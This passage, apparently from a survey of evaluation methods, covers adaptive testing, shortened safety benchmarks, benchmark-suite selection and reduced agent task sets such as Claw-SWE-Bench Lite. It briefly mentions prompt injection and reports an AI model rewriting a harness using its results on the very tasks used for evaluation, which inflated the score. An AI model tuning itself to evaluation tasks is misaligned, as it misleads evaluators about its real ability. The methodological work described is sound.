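Adaptive selection mainly made results steadier. Hofmann and colleagues measured how much a model's result changed from one saved version to the next, relative to its overall improvement. With 100 questions, this variation was 6.1 for adaptive tests, 17.8 for random questions scored by ability, and 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks.

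Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models, enough for most human testing programmes. Their adaptive test uses at least 30 questions and stops once the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, it used 41 on average. When they converted abilities back to percentages of correct answers, the error was 2.0 points with the adaptive test and 2.4 with 100 random questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the errors were 2.3 points with 48 adaptive questions and 2.1 with 100 random ones. An evaluator who only wants the benchmark score thus gets about the same accuracy from half as many questions. Li and colleagues did not test random sets as short as the adaptive ones, so part of this reduction may be possible without adaptive selection.

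Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. Their method concentrates on pairs of models whose order is still unclear and tends to test the cheaper one. When it ranked one model above another, it was right 99 percent of the time, but it left about half of the pairs as ties. The fixed set did best on four of nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, as many as the adaptive test. But with three models from developers absent from the calibration data, the fixed set put most of the pairs in the wrong order on both TruthfulQA measures. Balkır and colleagues estimate that recovering the cost of calibration takes about 70 later evaluations.

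The results for safety benchmarks are broadly similar. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about 10 adaptively chosen prompts were enough for several individual benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues needed 6 prompts on AIR-Bench and 17 on HarmBench, but 51 on Anthropic Red Team and 78 on WMDP.

Adaptive testing has practical drawbacks too. Ling and colleagues note that it takes longer, because each question depends on the previous answer, and that results are harder to compare and reproduce when every model answers different questions. Evaluators can run a fixed set all at once and have experts read it beforehand. But every model sees all the questions in a fixed set, so a developer who learns them can train on them. Li and colleagues reduce this risk in adaptive testing by choosing each question at random from the five most informative, and report exposure rates below 12 percent.

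### What rank agreement leaves out

A short set can rank ten models correctly even if all ten are dangerous. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences between models. On Anthropic Red Team, a model that scored 0.999 for safety gave one unsafe answer and a model that scored 0.957 gave 43, but the two could be adjacent in the ranking.

Rare failures are the most serious omission. A model that answers 1 percent of AIR-Bench unsafely fails on about 57 prompts. Six randomly chosen prompts have a 6 percent chance of including at least one of those 57, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes 299 prompts. Selecting prompts by information may raise or lower the chance, because the rules favor prompts that distinguish the training models from one another, not prompts that a new model would fail.

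Spagliardi and colleagues also discard every prompt whose results have a variance of 0.01 or less. With 29 to 82 models, one differing result gives a variance of at least 0.012, so the filter removes only the prompts on which all the models agree. This makes sense for ranking those models, because such prompts can't separate them. But evaluators would want to know if a new model helped with a request that every earlier model had refused, and the short set would not include that request.

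Scoring each answer as safe or unsafe hides differences in severity. An answer just short of the top safety rating counts the same as one that gives detailed instructions for an attack.

Six prompts also cover at most 6 of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories. Spagliardi and colleagues' rules include no content requirement, and neither do the adaptive algorithms that Hofmann, Li and Balkır and their colleagues tested. Li and colleagues warn that shortened benchmarks may overemphasize narrow skills without explicit content balancing, which they say takes extensive manual tuning in a fixed set. Test constructors would disagree about the tuning, because they have written content quotas into integer programs for decades, and AIR-Bench's prompts already have category labels. The main difficulty is that including one prompt from every category takes 314 prompts, or 5.5 percent of the benchmark, which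 is far more than the ranking needs.

The content problem is worse if a benchmark measures more than one trait. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that the model reads. When a statistical model with a single ability is fitted to such a benchmark, prompts that measure the less common trait usually get low discriminations, because success on them depends little on the main trait. Selecting prompts by information then drops them. The shortened benchmark looks more like a test of one trait than the original did, but its ranking can still agree with the full score because that score mostly reflects the main trait.

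Spagliardi and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, so they did not assume that all six measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks together and found that three factors explain most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Averaging the short sets into one safety ranking would lose these distinctions. For example, if HarmBench and WMDP were averaged, a model's poor knowledge of biology could offset its compliance with harmful requests.

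## Choosing whole benchmarks for a suite

An evaluator also has to decide which benchmarks to run on a new model. Leaderboards run every model on dozens of benchmarks, and much of that work is redundant because the scores are strongly correlated. For instance, models that score high in college chemistry usually score high in high-school chemistry too. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, looked for the few benchmarks whose scores best predict a model's scores on all the others.

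### Predicting the omitted scores

The method starts from a table with a row for each earlier model and a column for each benchmark. Smola standardizes every column, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average earlier model. The best linear prediction of a model's score on one benchmark is then its score on another times the correlation between the two. If the correlation is 0.9 and a new model scores 1 on the first benchmark, its predicted score on the second is 0.9. When the model has scores on several benchmarks, the prediction comes from a linear regression on all of them, with coefficients calculated from the same correlations.

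The quality of the predictions is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared standardized scores),

where both sums run over the new models' scores on the omitted benchmarks. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions. At 0 they are no better than giving every model the earlier models' average, and below 0 they are worse than that.

### Explained variance and facility location

An evaluator has to choose the benchmarks before seeing any of the new scores, so the objective has to come from the earlier models. Explained variance is the most direct one. For each benchmark, it takes the share of the variance that a regression on the selected benchmarks explains, and adds up these shares over all N benchmarks. A selected benchmark predicts itself, so its share is 1. If the estimated correlations were exact, the expected R² after selecting k benchmarks would be

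(explained variance − k) / (N − k).

Facility location is simpler. It takes each benchmark's highest correlation with any selected benchmark, counts negative correlations as 0, and adds up the results. The name comes from the problem of opening a few warehouses so that every customer is close to one. Yao and colleagues had already used it to select benchmarks.

Here is an invented table of correlations between five benchmarks.

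| | Chemistry A | Chemistry B | Mathematics | Coding | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chemistry B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mathematics | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Coding | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Poetry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The first pick is Chemistry A, whose row has the largest sum, 2.8. The credits are now 1 for Chemistry A, 0.9 for Chemistry B, 0.4 each for Mathematics and Coding, and 0.1 for Poetry. Adding Mathematics would raise its own credit by 0.6, Coding's by 0.4 and Poetry's by 0.1, for a total gain of 1.1. The next table gives the gain from every candidate at each step.

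| Candidate | First pick | After Chemistry A | After Chemistry A and Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry A | 2.8 | – | – |
| Chemistry B | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mathematics | 2.7 | 1.1 | – |
| Coding | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Poetry | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Chemistry A and Mathematics together score 3.9, and no other pair scores higher. Their explained variance is 3.50, which includes 2.00 for the pair itself, so the expected R² on the other three benchmarks averages 1.50/3, or 0.50. The pair explains 81 percent of the variance in Chemistry B and 65 percent in Coding, but only 4 percent in Poetry.

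Smola compared these two coverage objectives with two older ones from sensor placement, the problem of where to put a few thermometers to learn the most about temperatures across an area. Entropy measures how uncertain the selected scores are jointly, so greedy selection by entropy always adds the benchmark that the earlier picks predict worst. After Chemistry A, it adds Poetry, and the expected R² falls to 0.39. Mutual information measures how much the selected scores reduce uncertainty about the rest. Greedy selection by mutual information first picks the benchmark that all the others together predict best, such as one whose score is roughly an average of several others, even if it predicts none of them well.

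### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

In the table of gains, no benchmark's gain increases from left to right as the suite grows. Coding would add 2.6 at the start, 1.0 after Chemistry A is selected, and 0.2 after Mathematics is selected too. An objective is called submodular if the gain from adding an item never increases as the set grows. Facility location is always submodular, because a new benchmark adds credit only where it beats the best one already selected, and adding benchmarks never makes that best one worse.

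If adding a benchmark never lowers the objective, submodularity guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the best possible score. Suppose the best set of k benchmarks scores higher than the current selection. Adding all k would close the gap, and because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each one separately total at least as much as the gap. At least one of them must therefore close at least a kth of it, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is 0.33 for five picks and never exceeds 1/e, or 0.37.

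The maximin objective of test assembly has no such guarantee. In Baker's five-item example, item 1 raises the lower of the two information values by 0.07 on its own, but by 1.0 when added after item 5. The gain grows instead of shrinking, and greedy selection reached only half of the optimum in this example.

Explained variance is not submodular either. In a version of Smola's counterexample, one benchmark tests reading, a second has word problems that depend equally on reading and mathematics, and three others mostly test mathematics. The reading benchmark adds 1.5 to the explained variance if it comes first and 1.85 if it comes after the word problems, because the regression can then subtract the reading component from the word-problem score and recover the mathematics component.

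The 63 percent guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because the total includes a full point for each selected benchmark predicting itself, whichever benchmarks are selected. In the example, 63 percent of 3.9 is 2.5, only half a point more than the 2 points that any pair gets this way. Greedy selection usually does far better than its guarantee. On four of Smola's score tables, the greedy sets of three benchmarks averaged at least 98.8 percent of the best facility-location score and at least 97.7 percent of the best explained variance.

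Facility location can be written as an integer linear program with a yes-or-no variable for each benchmark and, for each pair, another that assigns one benchmark to the other. An exact solver could therefore close the remaining gap, but the gap is so small that the choice between greedy and exact selection hardly matters here. Both methods use the estimated correlations, and neither the greedy guarantee nor an exact solution limits the prediction error for a real new model.

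### Eleven score tables

Smola tested the objectives on 11 tables of public results. The largest has the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, each treated as a separate benchmark. The MTEB table covers 263 models that turn text into numerical vectors, with scores on 56 tasks. Another table combines 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards for 118 models, but 69 percent of its cells are empty. BenchPress, which has 83 models and 49 benchmarks from papers and developers' reports, is about as sparse.

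For each table, Smola randomly divided the models into ten groups, five times over. Each group in turn served as the new models, giving 50 splits, and every method used the same splits. The table gives the average R² for one benchmark and for five.

| Score table | Benchmarks selected | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.832 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
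| MMLU | 5 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 1 | 0.659 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.502 |
| MTEB | 5 | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Merged | 1 | 0.317 | 0.490 | 0.084 | 0.490 | 0.260 |
| Merged | 5 | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 1 | −0.033 | −0.143 | −0.021 | −0.143 | 0.028 |
| BenchPress | 5 | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

The 11 tables contain 32 comparisons of each pair of methods, using three, five or ten benchmarks. Facility location was significantly better than entropy in 15 comparisons and significantly better than mutual information in 15, and it was never significantly worse than either. Explained variance beat facility location in six, by at most 0.005. The tables overlap and Smola did not correct for the number of comparisons, so these counts somewhat overstate the evidence, but the direction is consistent.

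On the merged table, selection by mutual information usually began with a poor predictor of the other benchmarks, the overall score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto. That score alone predicted the others with an R² of only 0.17, although by the estimated correlations they explain 95 percent of its variance. Selection by explained variance usually began with MMLU's astronomy questions, which predicted the others with an R² of 0.53.

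The first version of the paper, from May 2026, recommended mutual information for small budgets because it beat entropy there. That result was a numerical artifact. Standardized benchmarks all have the same variance, so they tie exactly for entropy's first pick, and rounding errors had determined which one was selected. Once Smola broke the tie by explained variance, entropy's first pick on MMLU was better than mutual information's. The revised version recommends facility location instead of mutual information.

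Selecting benchmarks has a large advantage over random choice when picking one benchmark, but a small advantage when picking several. On MTEB the advantage fell from 0.157 with one benchmark to 0.023 with five, which is within the noise. On MMLU five selected subjects reached 0.919 and five random ones 0.890, so the typical prediction error is 0.28 standard deviations instead of 0.33. Two underlying dimensions account for 90 percent of the variation in the MMLU scores, and almost any five subjects capture them. Ranking the subjects once by their average correlation with the others and taking the top five did worse than random choice, at 0.875, because the top subjects are close substitutes for one another.

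People can check the selections that facility location makes. On MMLU, it picked the same five subjects in all 50 splits. Of the five, professional psychology is the best predictor for 27 of the remaining subjects, miscellaneous for 21, and elementary mathematics for the other four. College mathematics and abstract algebra are not the best predictors of any other subject, but were included because the other three predicted them poorly.

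### An expected R² of 0.756 that became −0.085

On BenchPress, no method was significantly better than random choice. With five benchmarks selected by explained variance, the formula gave an expected R² of 0.756, but the actual value was −0.085, so assuming that every new model was average would have been more accurate. On MMLU, the expected value was 0.921 and the actual value was 0.920.

The shortfall comes mainly from errors in the estimated correlations. If the gaps in BenchPress were random, two benchmarks would have only about nine of the earlier models in common. With 1,176 pairs of benchmarks, some correlations will be far too high by chance, and an optimizer tends to select benchmarks with these correlations, just as it tends to select items with overestimated discriminations when it assembles a test. Missing scores among the new models account for less than a quarter of the shortfall.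 A simpler way of estimating the correlations raised the actual R² to 0.301 for explained variance and 0.291 for facility location, but the R² for random selection also rose, to 0.230, and the difference is not significant.

Having fewer earlier models hurts the results much more on some tables than on others. When Smola estimated the correlations from a tenth of the models, facility location kept an R² of 0.918 on MMLU, where a tenth is about 545 models with complete scores. On the merged table, a tenth is about 12 models, and the R² fell from 0.614 to 0.137, no better than random selection. An evaluator can detect this problem beforehand by holding back some of the earlier models and comparing the expected R² with the actual one.

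### A budget of 140 questions

Benchmarks differ in length, so limiting a suite by its number of benchmarks is rarely the right choice. MMLU's subjects, for example, have between 100 and 1,534 questions each. When the total number of questions is limited instead, Smola repeatedly adds the benchmark with the largest gain per question among those that still fit.

This rule can fail badly on its own. Suppose the limit is 100 questions, one benchmark gains 0.2 for 10 questions, and another gains 1.8 for 100. The first has the better ratio, but choosing it leaves no room for the second. The method therefore also finds the best single benchmark within the limit, and keeps either that benchmark or the set chosen by the rule, whichever scores higher. For facility location, the result is guaranteed to reach at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32 percent, of the best score possible within the limit, again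 as measured by the estimated correlations.

One percent of MMLU is 140 questions, enough for one small subject.

| Method at 1 percent of MMLU's questions | R² |
|---|---|
| Facility location, gain per question | 0.836 |
| Random choice among subjects that fit | 0.707 |
| Facility location, ignoring cost | 0.373 |

The cost-aware choice comes close to the 0.860 of the best single subject regardless of cost. The version that ignores cost takes the first subject on its usual list that fits. The large subjects at the top don't fit, so it probably ends up with a small one such as abstract algebra, which was on the list only because no other subject predicted it.

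At larger budgets, the simplest rule, which is to choose the subjects with the fewest questions first, is hard to beat. It did slightly better than cost-aware facility location at 2, 3 and 5 percent of the questions, and slightly worse at the other four budgets that Smola tried. On MTEB, accounting for cost made no significant difference.

Both results depend on what the evaluator counts against the budget. Even a short benchmark takes work to set up, and when Smola added a fixed amount for each benchmark, choosing the shortest first did worse at nearly every MMLU budget. The number of questions can also be a poor guide to computing cost. In HELM Lite, a smaller version of the HELM collection, the number of questions correlates at only 0.14 with the number of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for.

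Smola also compared whole benchmarks with questions drawn at random from all 62 benchmarks in one of the tables. Whole benchmarks predicted the full set of scores better at 800 or more questions per model. The comparison did not include questions selected by item information.

### Predicting scores and measuring ability

A testing agency sets a target for the precision of an ability estimate, and the mix of items in its bank affects only how well a test can meet that target. In benchmark selection, the mix of benchmarks in the score table helps define the target, because every column counts equally. Adding three more chemistry benchmarks therefore gives chemistry more weight, even if nobody intended that.

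A benchmark that resembles no other is also easy to leave out, like Poetry in the example, and the selected benchmarks then give almost no information about it. That may be acceptable for poetry, but not for a test of whether a model helps with bioweapons. Smola notes that an evaluator can put mandatory benchmarks into the set first and let the greedy rule fill the remaining places. Benchmarks missing from the table get no coverage. When Smola removed one type of MTEB task at a time before selection, the selected benchmarks predicted the missing type no better than random ones.

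Correlations also depend on which models are in the table, just as classical item statistics depend on who takes the test. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across a wide range of models, but the evaluator cares only about a group whose scores on the first benchmark are half as spread out. The usual correction for restricted range gives a correlation of about 0.72 within that group. A single R² for all new models doesn't show this drop, whereas an information target can specify the precision wanted at the ability level where the evaluator has to make a decision.

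Psychometricians face the same conflict when one test has two purposes. In *Dealing with multiple criteria in test assembly*, Veldkamp and Matteucci shortened the general part of a test that helps school-leavers choose a faculty at the University of Bologna from 30 items to 10. Scores on the form with the most information correlated only weakly with scores on the faculty-specific parts (0.05 for languages, 0.09 for arts and 0.23 for politics). They also selected items to raise these correlations, both alone and together with information. A correlation with an outside score isn't a sum over the items, so they could not use a linear program. Instead, they swapped items at random within each content category, keeping improvements and occasionally accepting a worse test to avoid getting stuck.

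### An integer program for several abilities

When benchmark scores vary along a few dimensions, another approach is to measure those dimensions directly. In psychometric terms, the test must then estimate several abilities. Van der Linden (1996), in *Assembling Tests for the Measurement of Multiple Traits*, formulated a linear-programming model for this problem, with a target for the error variance (the squared standard error) of each ability estimate.

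With two abilities, an item has two discriminations, a_1 and a_2, and the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_1θ_1 + a_2θ_2 − d))),

where d sets the difficulty. A high value of one ability can make up for a low value of the other. The precision of the test depends on three sums over the selected items:

- A, the sum of a_1² P(1 − P)
- B, the sum of a_2² P(1 − P)
- C, the sum of a_1a_2 P(1 − P).

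The error variance of the first ability estimate is approximately

1 / (A − C²/B),

and the formula for the second has A and B exchanged. A and B are the information about each ability if the other is known, and C measures how far the items mix the two. Take twenty items that all have a_1 = a_2 = 1, and a test-taker with an even chance on each of them. A, B and C are then all 5, so the denominator is 0 and the variance is infinite. The answers show the sum of the two abilities but can't separate them. If ten items measure only the first ability and ten only the second, each with a discrimination of 1.41, A and B are still about 5, but C is 0. The variance is then 0.2 and the standard error 0.45.

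A, B and C are linear in the x's, but the variances are not. One way to keep the program linear is to set minimums for A and B and a maximum for C at each chosen combination of abilities. For example, if A and B are at least 5 and C is at most 2, neither variance can exceed 0.24. Quotas, length limits and rules about item sets can stay unchanged.

Van der Linden applied the model to a pool of ACT mathematics items that measure two abilities. His later paper on adaptive tests, *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing with a Minimum Error-Variance Criterion* (1997), distinguishes three situations. An agency may want to report a single weighted combination of the abilities. It may want only one of them, as when a mathematics test also requires reading, and can then ignore the variance of the other. Or it may want separate sections that each measure one ability well. An evaluator who runs coding tasks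 with long written instructions faces the same choice, because the results reflect reading as well as coding.

Later work replaced separate targets with a single criterion. *Multidimensional constrained test assembly* used the A-criterion, which minimizes the sum of the variances, and the D-criterion, which maximizes the determinant of the information matrix. Both gave good results for a two-ability mathematics pool. Smola's comparison uses the same criteria, since explained variance is the A-criterion applied to the prediction errors and entropy is the D-criterion. The A-criterion did better in that comparison because R² also depends on a sum of squared errors.

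### General abilities across 163 tasks

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) selected individual questions from many benchmarks and used the answers to estimate a model's abilities. They judged the estimates by how well these predicted the model's scores on tasks it had not attempted. For this, they ran 65 language models on all 109,564 questions in a collection of 163 tasks.

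A single factor explains almost 70 percent of the variance in their results. Their statistical model therefore has a general ability that affects every question, together with a small number of narrower abilities that affect questions to different degrees. The adaptive test works as follows:

1. Start from the average abilities of the earlier models, with the uncertainty implied by their spread.
2. For each available question, calculate how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty of the predicted results on the target tasks.
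3. Ask the question with the largest reduction.
4. Update the ability estimates and return to step 2.

Minimizing the uncertainty of the predictions, rather than of the abilities, weights each ability by its effect on the target tasks. If only one safety task among 112 depends on a particular ability, the test will include few questions on it. Van der Linden's separate targets would ensure that the test still measures that ability adequately, but the evaluator would have to specify how precisely to measure it.

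Krumdick and colleagues calibrated the questions on 55 AI models and tested the method on the other ten, repeating this for 20 random splits. Predicted scores on 112 held-out tasks were off by an average of less than 7 percentage points after 16 questions and less than 6 after 128. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because each actual score comes from only 128 questions and would vary by a few points with a different set. When the questions and the target came from the same task, a statistical model with one ability did just as well, with an error of 5.4 points after 16 questions, compared with 5.5 when the narrower abilities were included. The narrower abilities help mainly when questions from one kind of task are used to predict scores on another.

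The cost of a single question also varies widely across benchmarks. A question about errors in tables, from one of the harder collections, cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as an MMLU question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each question's expected benefit by the average number of tokens that earlier models had used on it. Bringing the error down to 7 points then took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. Choosing the cheapest questions without considering how informative they were did much worse.

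The 55 calibration models had already answered every question in the held-out tasks, so those tasks were new only to the ten test models. Applying the method to a newly published benchmark would first require results from many earlier models. Krumdick and colleagues also excluded models that reason at length from their main analysis, although a small trial with one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no clear loss of accuracy. Their collection consists mostly of short questions with definite answers, and they warn that long, multi-step tasks or complex tool use may depend on abilities that these questions don't measure.

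## Choosing agent tasks under quotas and cost limits

Spagliardi and colleagues paid less than $4 to run a model on more than 12,000 short safety questions. Running an agent on one coding task can cost that much. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $3.26 per task on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects. The average cost per task ranges from $0.08 for the cheapest agent to $32 for the most expensive.

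Costs also differ between tasks. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) compared 34 agent runs on 48 SWE-bench tasks. Tasks that fewer than 30 percent of the runs solved cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, and tasks that 30 to 70 percent solved cost $2.59. Ndzomga derives a selection rule from item information that keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved. The rule preserves rankings well, but it leaves out the most expensive tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies found that estimating the full benchmark's cost from tasks in the 30 to 70 percent range gives a figure 20.4 percent too low.

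An agent may also solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. They calculated that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement (cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026).

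A shorter test makes small differences even harder to detect. Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks once each, and one agent wins on all m tasks where their results differ. The probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)^m, which falls below 5 percent only if m is at least 6. Srinivasan and Menzies conclude that 48 tasks cannot establish any gap smaller than 6/48, or 12.5 points. With 80 tasks, the smallest gap is 7.5 points.

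### Eighty tasks from Claw-SWE-Bench

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The benchmark has 350 coding tasks in eight language groups of 42 to 50 tasks each. Running all of them with one harness cost between $8 and $1,399, depending on the model. The benchmark also has an 80-task Lite version for everyday debugging.

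The blueprint requires ten tasks from each language group. Zheng and colleagues also divide each group into quarters by difficulty, measured by how often earlier agents solved each task, and take 2, 3, 3 and 2 tasks from the quarters. The calibration data come from one run of each of 21 harness-model pairs (seven harnesses with three models each).

The objective penalizes two kinds of error within each language group:

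- For each pair, the difference between its success rate on the ten selected tasks and its rate on the whole group.
- For any two pairs whose rates on the whole group differ by more than 0.05, the amount by which the better one's lead on the selected tasks falls short of 0.025.

Success rates on ten tasks move in steps of 0.1, so any lead satisfies the second requirement. The penalty is 0.025 for a tie and 0.125 for a reversal by one task.

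A separate rule keeps Lite tasks about as expensive as those in the full benchmark, but it doesn't cap spending. For each pair, Zheng and colleagues divide the mean cost of a Lite task by the mean cost of a task in the full benchmark, then take the logarithm. The absolute values of these logarithms may average at most 0.10, which corresponds to a deviation of about 10 percent.

The search starts from a random selection that meets the quotas. It then swaps a selected task for an unselected one from the same language and difficulty quarter, so the quotas still hold. It restarts many times from new selections. The replacement phase of the ETS heuristic used the same kind of swap.

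### How well the 80 tasks reproduced the full benchmark

On the 21 calibration pairs, the average success rate was 66.10 percent on the full benchmark and 66.07 percent on Lite. For individual pairs, the two rates differed by an average of 0.81 points. These figures mainly show that the search worked, since it chose the tasks to match these results. Lite has 22.9 percent of the tasks, but a Lite run cost 25.3 percent as much as a full run, so the selected tasks are about 11 percent more expensive than average.

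The better test uses six pairs that weren't used to select the tasks, including four new models and one new harness. Their Lite scores, which came from separate runs, differed from their full scores by at most 1.70 points, and the ranking of the six stayed the same. The score on a random sample of 80 tasks would typically differ from the full score by four or five points.

Some of this agreement is probably luck. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between identical runs on 500 tasks. If the agents here vary as much, a single run on 80 tasks would have a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, even if the tasks were perfectly representative. The ranking was also fairly easy to preserve. Four of the six pairs used the OpenClaw harness, and only the top two of their models had close scores in Zheng and colleagues' full results for that harness (77.1, 74.6, 61.4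 and 48.6 percent).

The same noise affects the calibration data. For a language group of 43 tasks, it gives each pair's success rate a standard deviation of about 5 points, so many of the 5-point leads that the objective is meant to preserve may be due to chance in a single run. Zheng and colleagues ran each pair three times for their main comparison, and using all three runs to select tasks would have reduced this problem.

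### What an exact solution and parallel forms would add

Zheng and colleagues did not calculate how close their selection comes to the best possible one, which affected their choice of test length. They looked for the smallest number of tasks per language that met their criteria, and found 10 with 50 restarts but 8 with 500. Changing only the random seeds also gave either 8 or 10, and they chose 10 to be safe.

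A computer can find the exact optimum for a language group of 43 tasks by checking every selection that meets the difficulty quotas, since there are only about 60 million. An integer program can also handle both parts of the objective, with extra variables for the deviations, as in the weighted deviations model. Using eight tasks per language instead of ten would make Lite 20 percent shorter. But a closer fit to 21 noisy runs may not improve predictions for new agents, so ten is still a sensible choice.

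Parallel forms would be more useful. Developers who test every change on the same 80 tasks will gradually adapt their harness to those tasks. Zheng and colleagues show how this can happen on the full benchmark. They had an AI model rewrite one harness using the harness's results on all 350 tasks, which raised its score with GLM 5.1 from 62.9 to 65.7 percent. They warn that comparing it with other harnesses is unfair because the same tasks were used for both development and evaluation. Each difficulty quarter has at least ten tasks and a Lite form uses at most three of them, so the benchmark has enough tasks for three Lite forms with no overlap. A team could develop on one form and check its progress on another.

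Item information matters less, because Lite aims to reproduce scores and 21 pairs are too few to estimate discriminations well.

### Three other designs

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shortened four benchmarks for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) sampled SWE-bench Verified to compare harnesses paired with small models. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) used test logs from Microsoft's Excel Agent.

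| | Claw-SWE-Bench Lite | Computer use (OSWorld) | SWE-bench Verified sample | Spreadsheet tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks selected | 80 of 350 | 50 of 295 | 100 of 500 | 10 of 715 |
| Quotas | Language, difficulty | None | Repository, difficulty | None, but a preference for variety |
| Target | Scores and rankings on the full benchmark | Mix of result patterns in the full benchmark | None | Scores on the full benchmark |
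| Cost constraint | Mean cost near that of the full benchmark | None | None | None |
| Search | Single swaps, random restarts | Single swaps from 100 starting sets | Random draw | Greedy, without swaps |

None of the four designs uses item information, calculates an optimality bound or builds parallel forms.

### Swaps from 100 starting sets

Aggarwal and colleagues describe each task on the OSWorld benchmark by the results of nine agents, with a partial score and a pass or fail for each. Two tasks are close together if the same agents did well on both. The method then looks for the subset with the smallest energy distance from the full benchmark, which is

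2 × (average distance between selected tasks and all tasks) − (average distance among selected tasks) − (average distance among all tasks),

divided by a constant. Suppose there are four tasks and one agent, which scores 0, 0, 1 and 1. Selecting one task of each kind gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, a perfect match. Selecting both failed tasks gives 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

From each of 100 starting sets, the program repeatedly makes the swap that lowers the distance most until no swap helps. It keeps the best of the 100 results. To choose the test length, Aggarwal and colleagues left out one agent at a time, selected tasks with the others, and compared the omitted agent's score on the subset with its full score. They chose the shortest length at which the rank correlation was at least 0.95 and remained so with one task more or fewer.

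With 50 tasks, the scores of omitted agents were off by 2.16 points on average, compared with 4.02 for random samples balanced by difficulty. However, the error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51, so the result for 50 looks like luck. The evidence at 32 tasks is more convincing because Aggarwal and colleagues did not choose that length for its results. The swap method's average error at that length was 4.42 points, compared with 5.08 for balanced random samples.

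Item information would not have helped. With 32 tasks, a method based on a one-parameter item response model had an error of 8.08 points, compared with 5.95 for plain random samples. The method had only eight agents to learn from in each test.

An optimality bound would not have mattered much either. In a separate experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues asked a coding agent to invent better selection methods using the results of six models. Over 34 attempts, the error on those models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model the agent never saw rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With so few models, a better search does little to reduce the error on new ones.

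Selecting tasks without a limit on running time did no harm on OSWorld, where the selected 17 percent of tasks took 15 percent of the total running time. The lack of quotas is more serious. The final set includes tasks in a web browser, an image editor and office software, but no rule guarantees this, so an evaluator who needs results for each application would have to add one.

### A sample balanced by repository

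Zhao and colleagues needed 1,800 agent runs to compare 18 combinations of harness and model on 100 tasks. They drew the tasks at random within quotas for repository and difficulty, and gave small repositories more than their proportional share. The web framework Django accounts for 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 33 of the 100 in the sample, which includes both of the benchmark's tasks from the plotting library Seaborn.

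The average on the sample therefore doesn't estimate the average on the full benchmark. Weighting would bring it closer, since each Django task in the sample represents seven in the full benchmark and each Seaborn task represents one. This makes little difference to Zhao and colleagues' main finding, because switching harnesses changed the same model's success rate by up to 44 points. The sample is too small to rank close results, such as the 63 tasks that one harness solved with the model Qwen3-Coder and the 61 that another solved.

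Zhao and colleagues could hardly have used item information or calibrated targets, because there were very few results for comparable agents. Among 324 submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboards, they found only five that paired an unmodified small model with an established harness. Quotas require only task labels, so they are a good choice when there are no earlier results to learn from.

### Variety as a tie-breaker

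A full run of the Excel Agent benchmark takes about four hours and costs roughly $1,000. Vasilescu and colleagues select tasks greedily, adding at each step the task that most improves a regression's prediction of the full score. Many candidates are almost equally good at each step, so the method treats those within a small tolerance of the best as tied. Among these, it picks the task that adds the most variety according to a taxonomy of spreadsheet tasks, which covers properties such as table size, task type and subject area.

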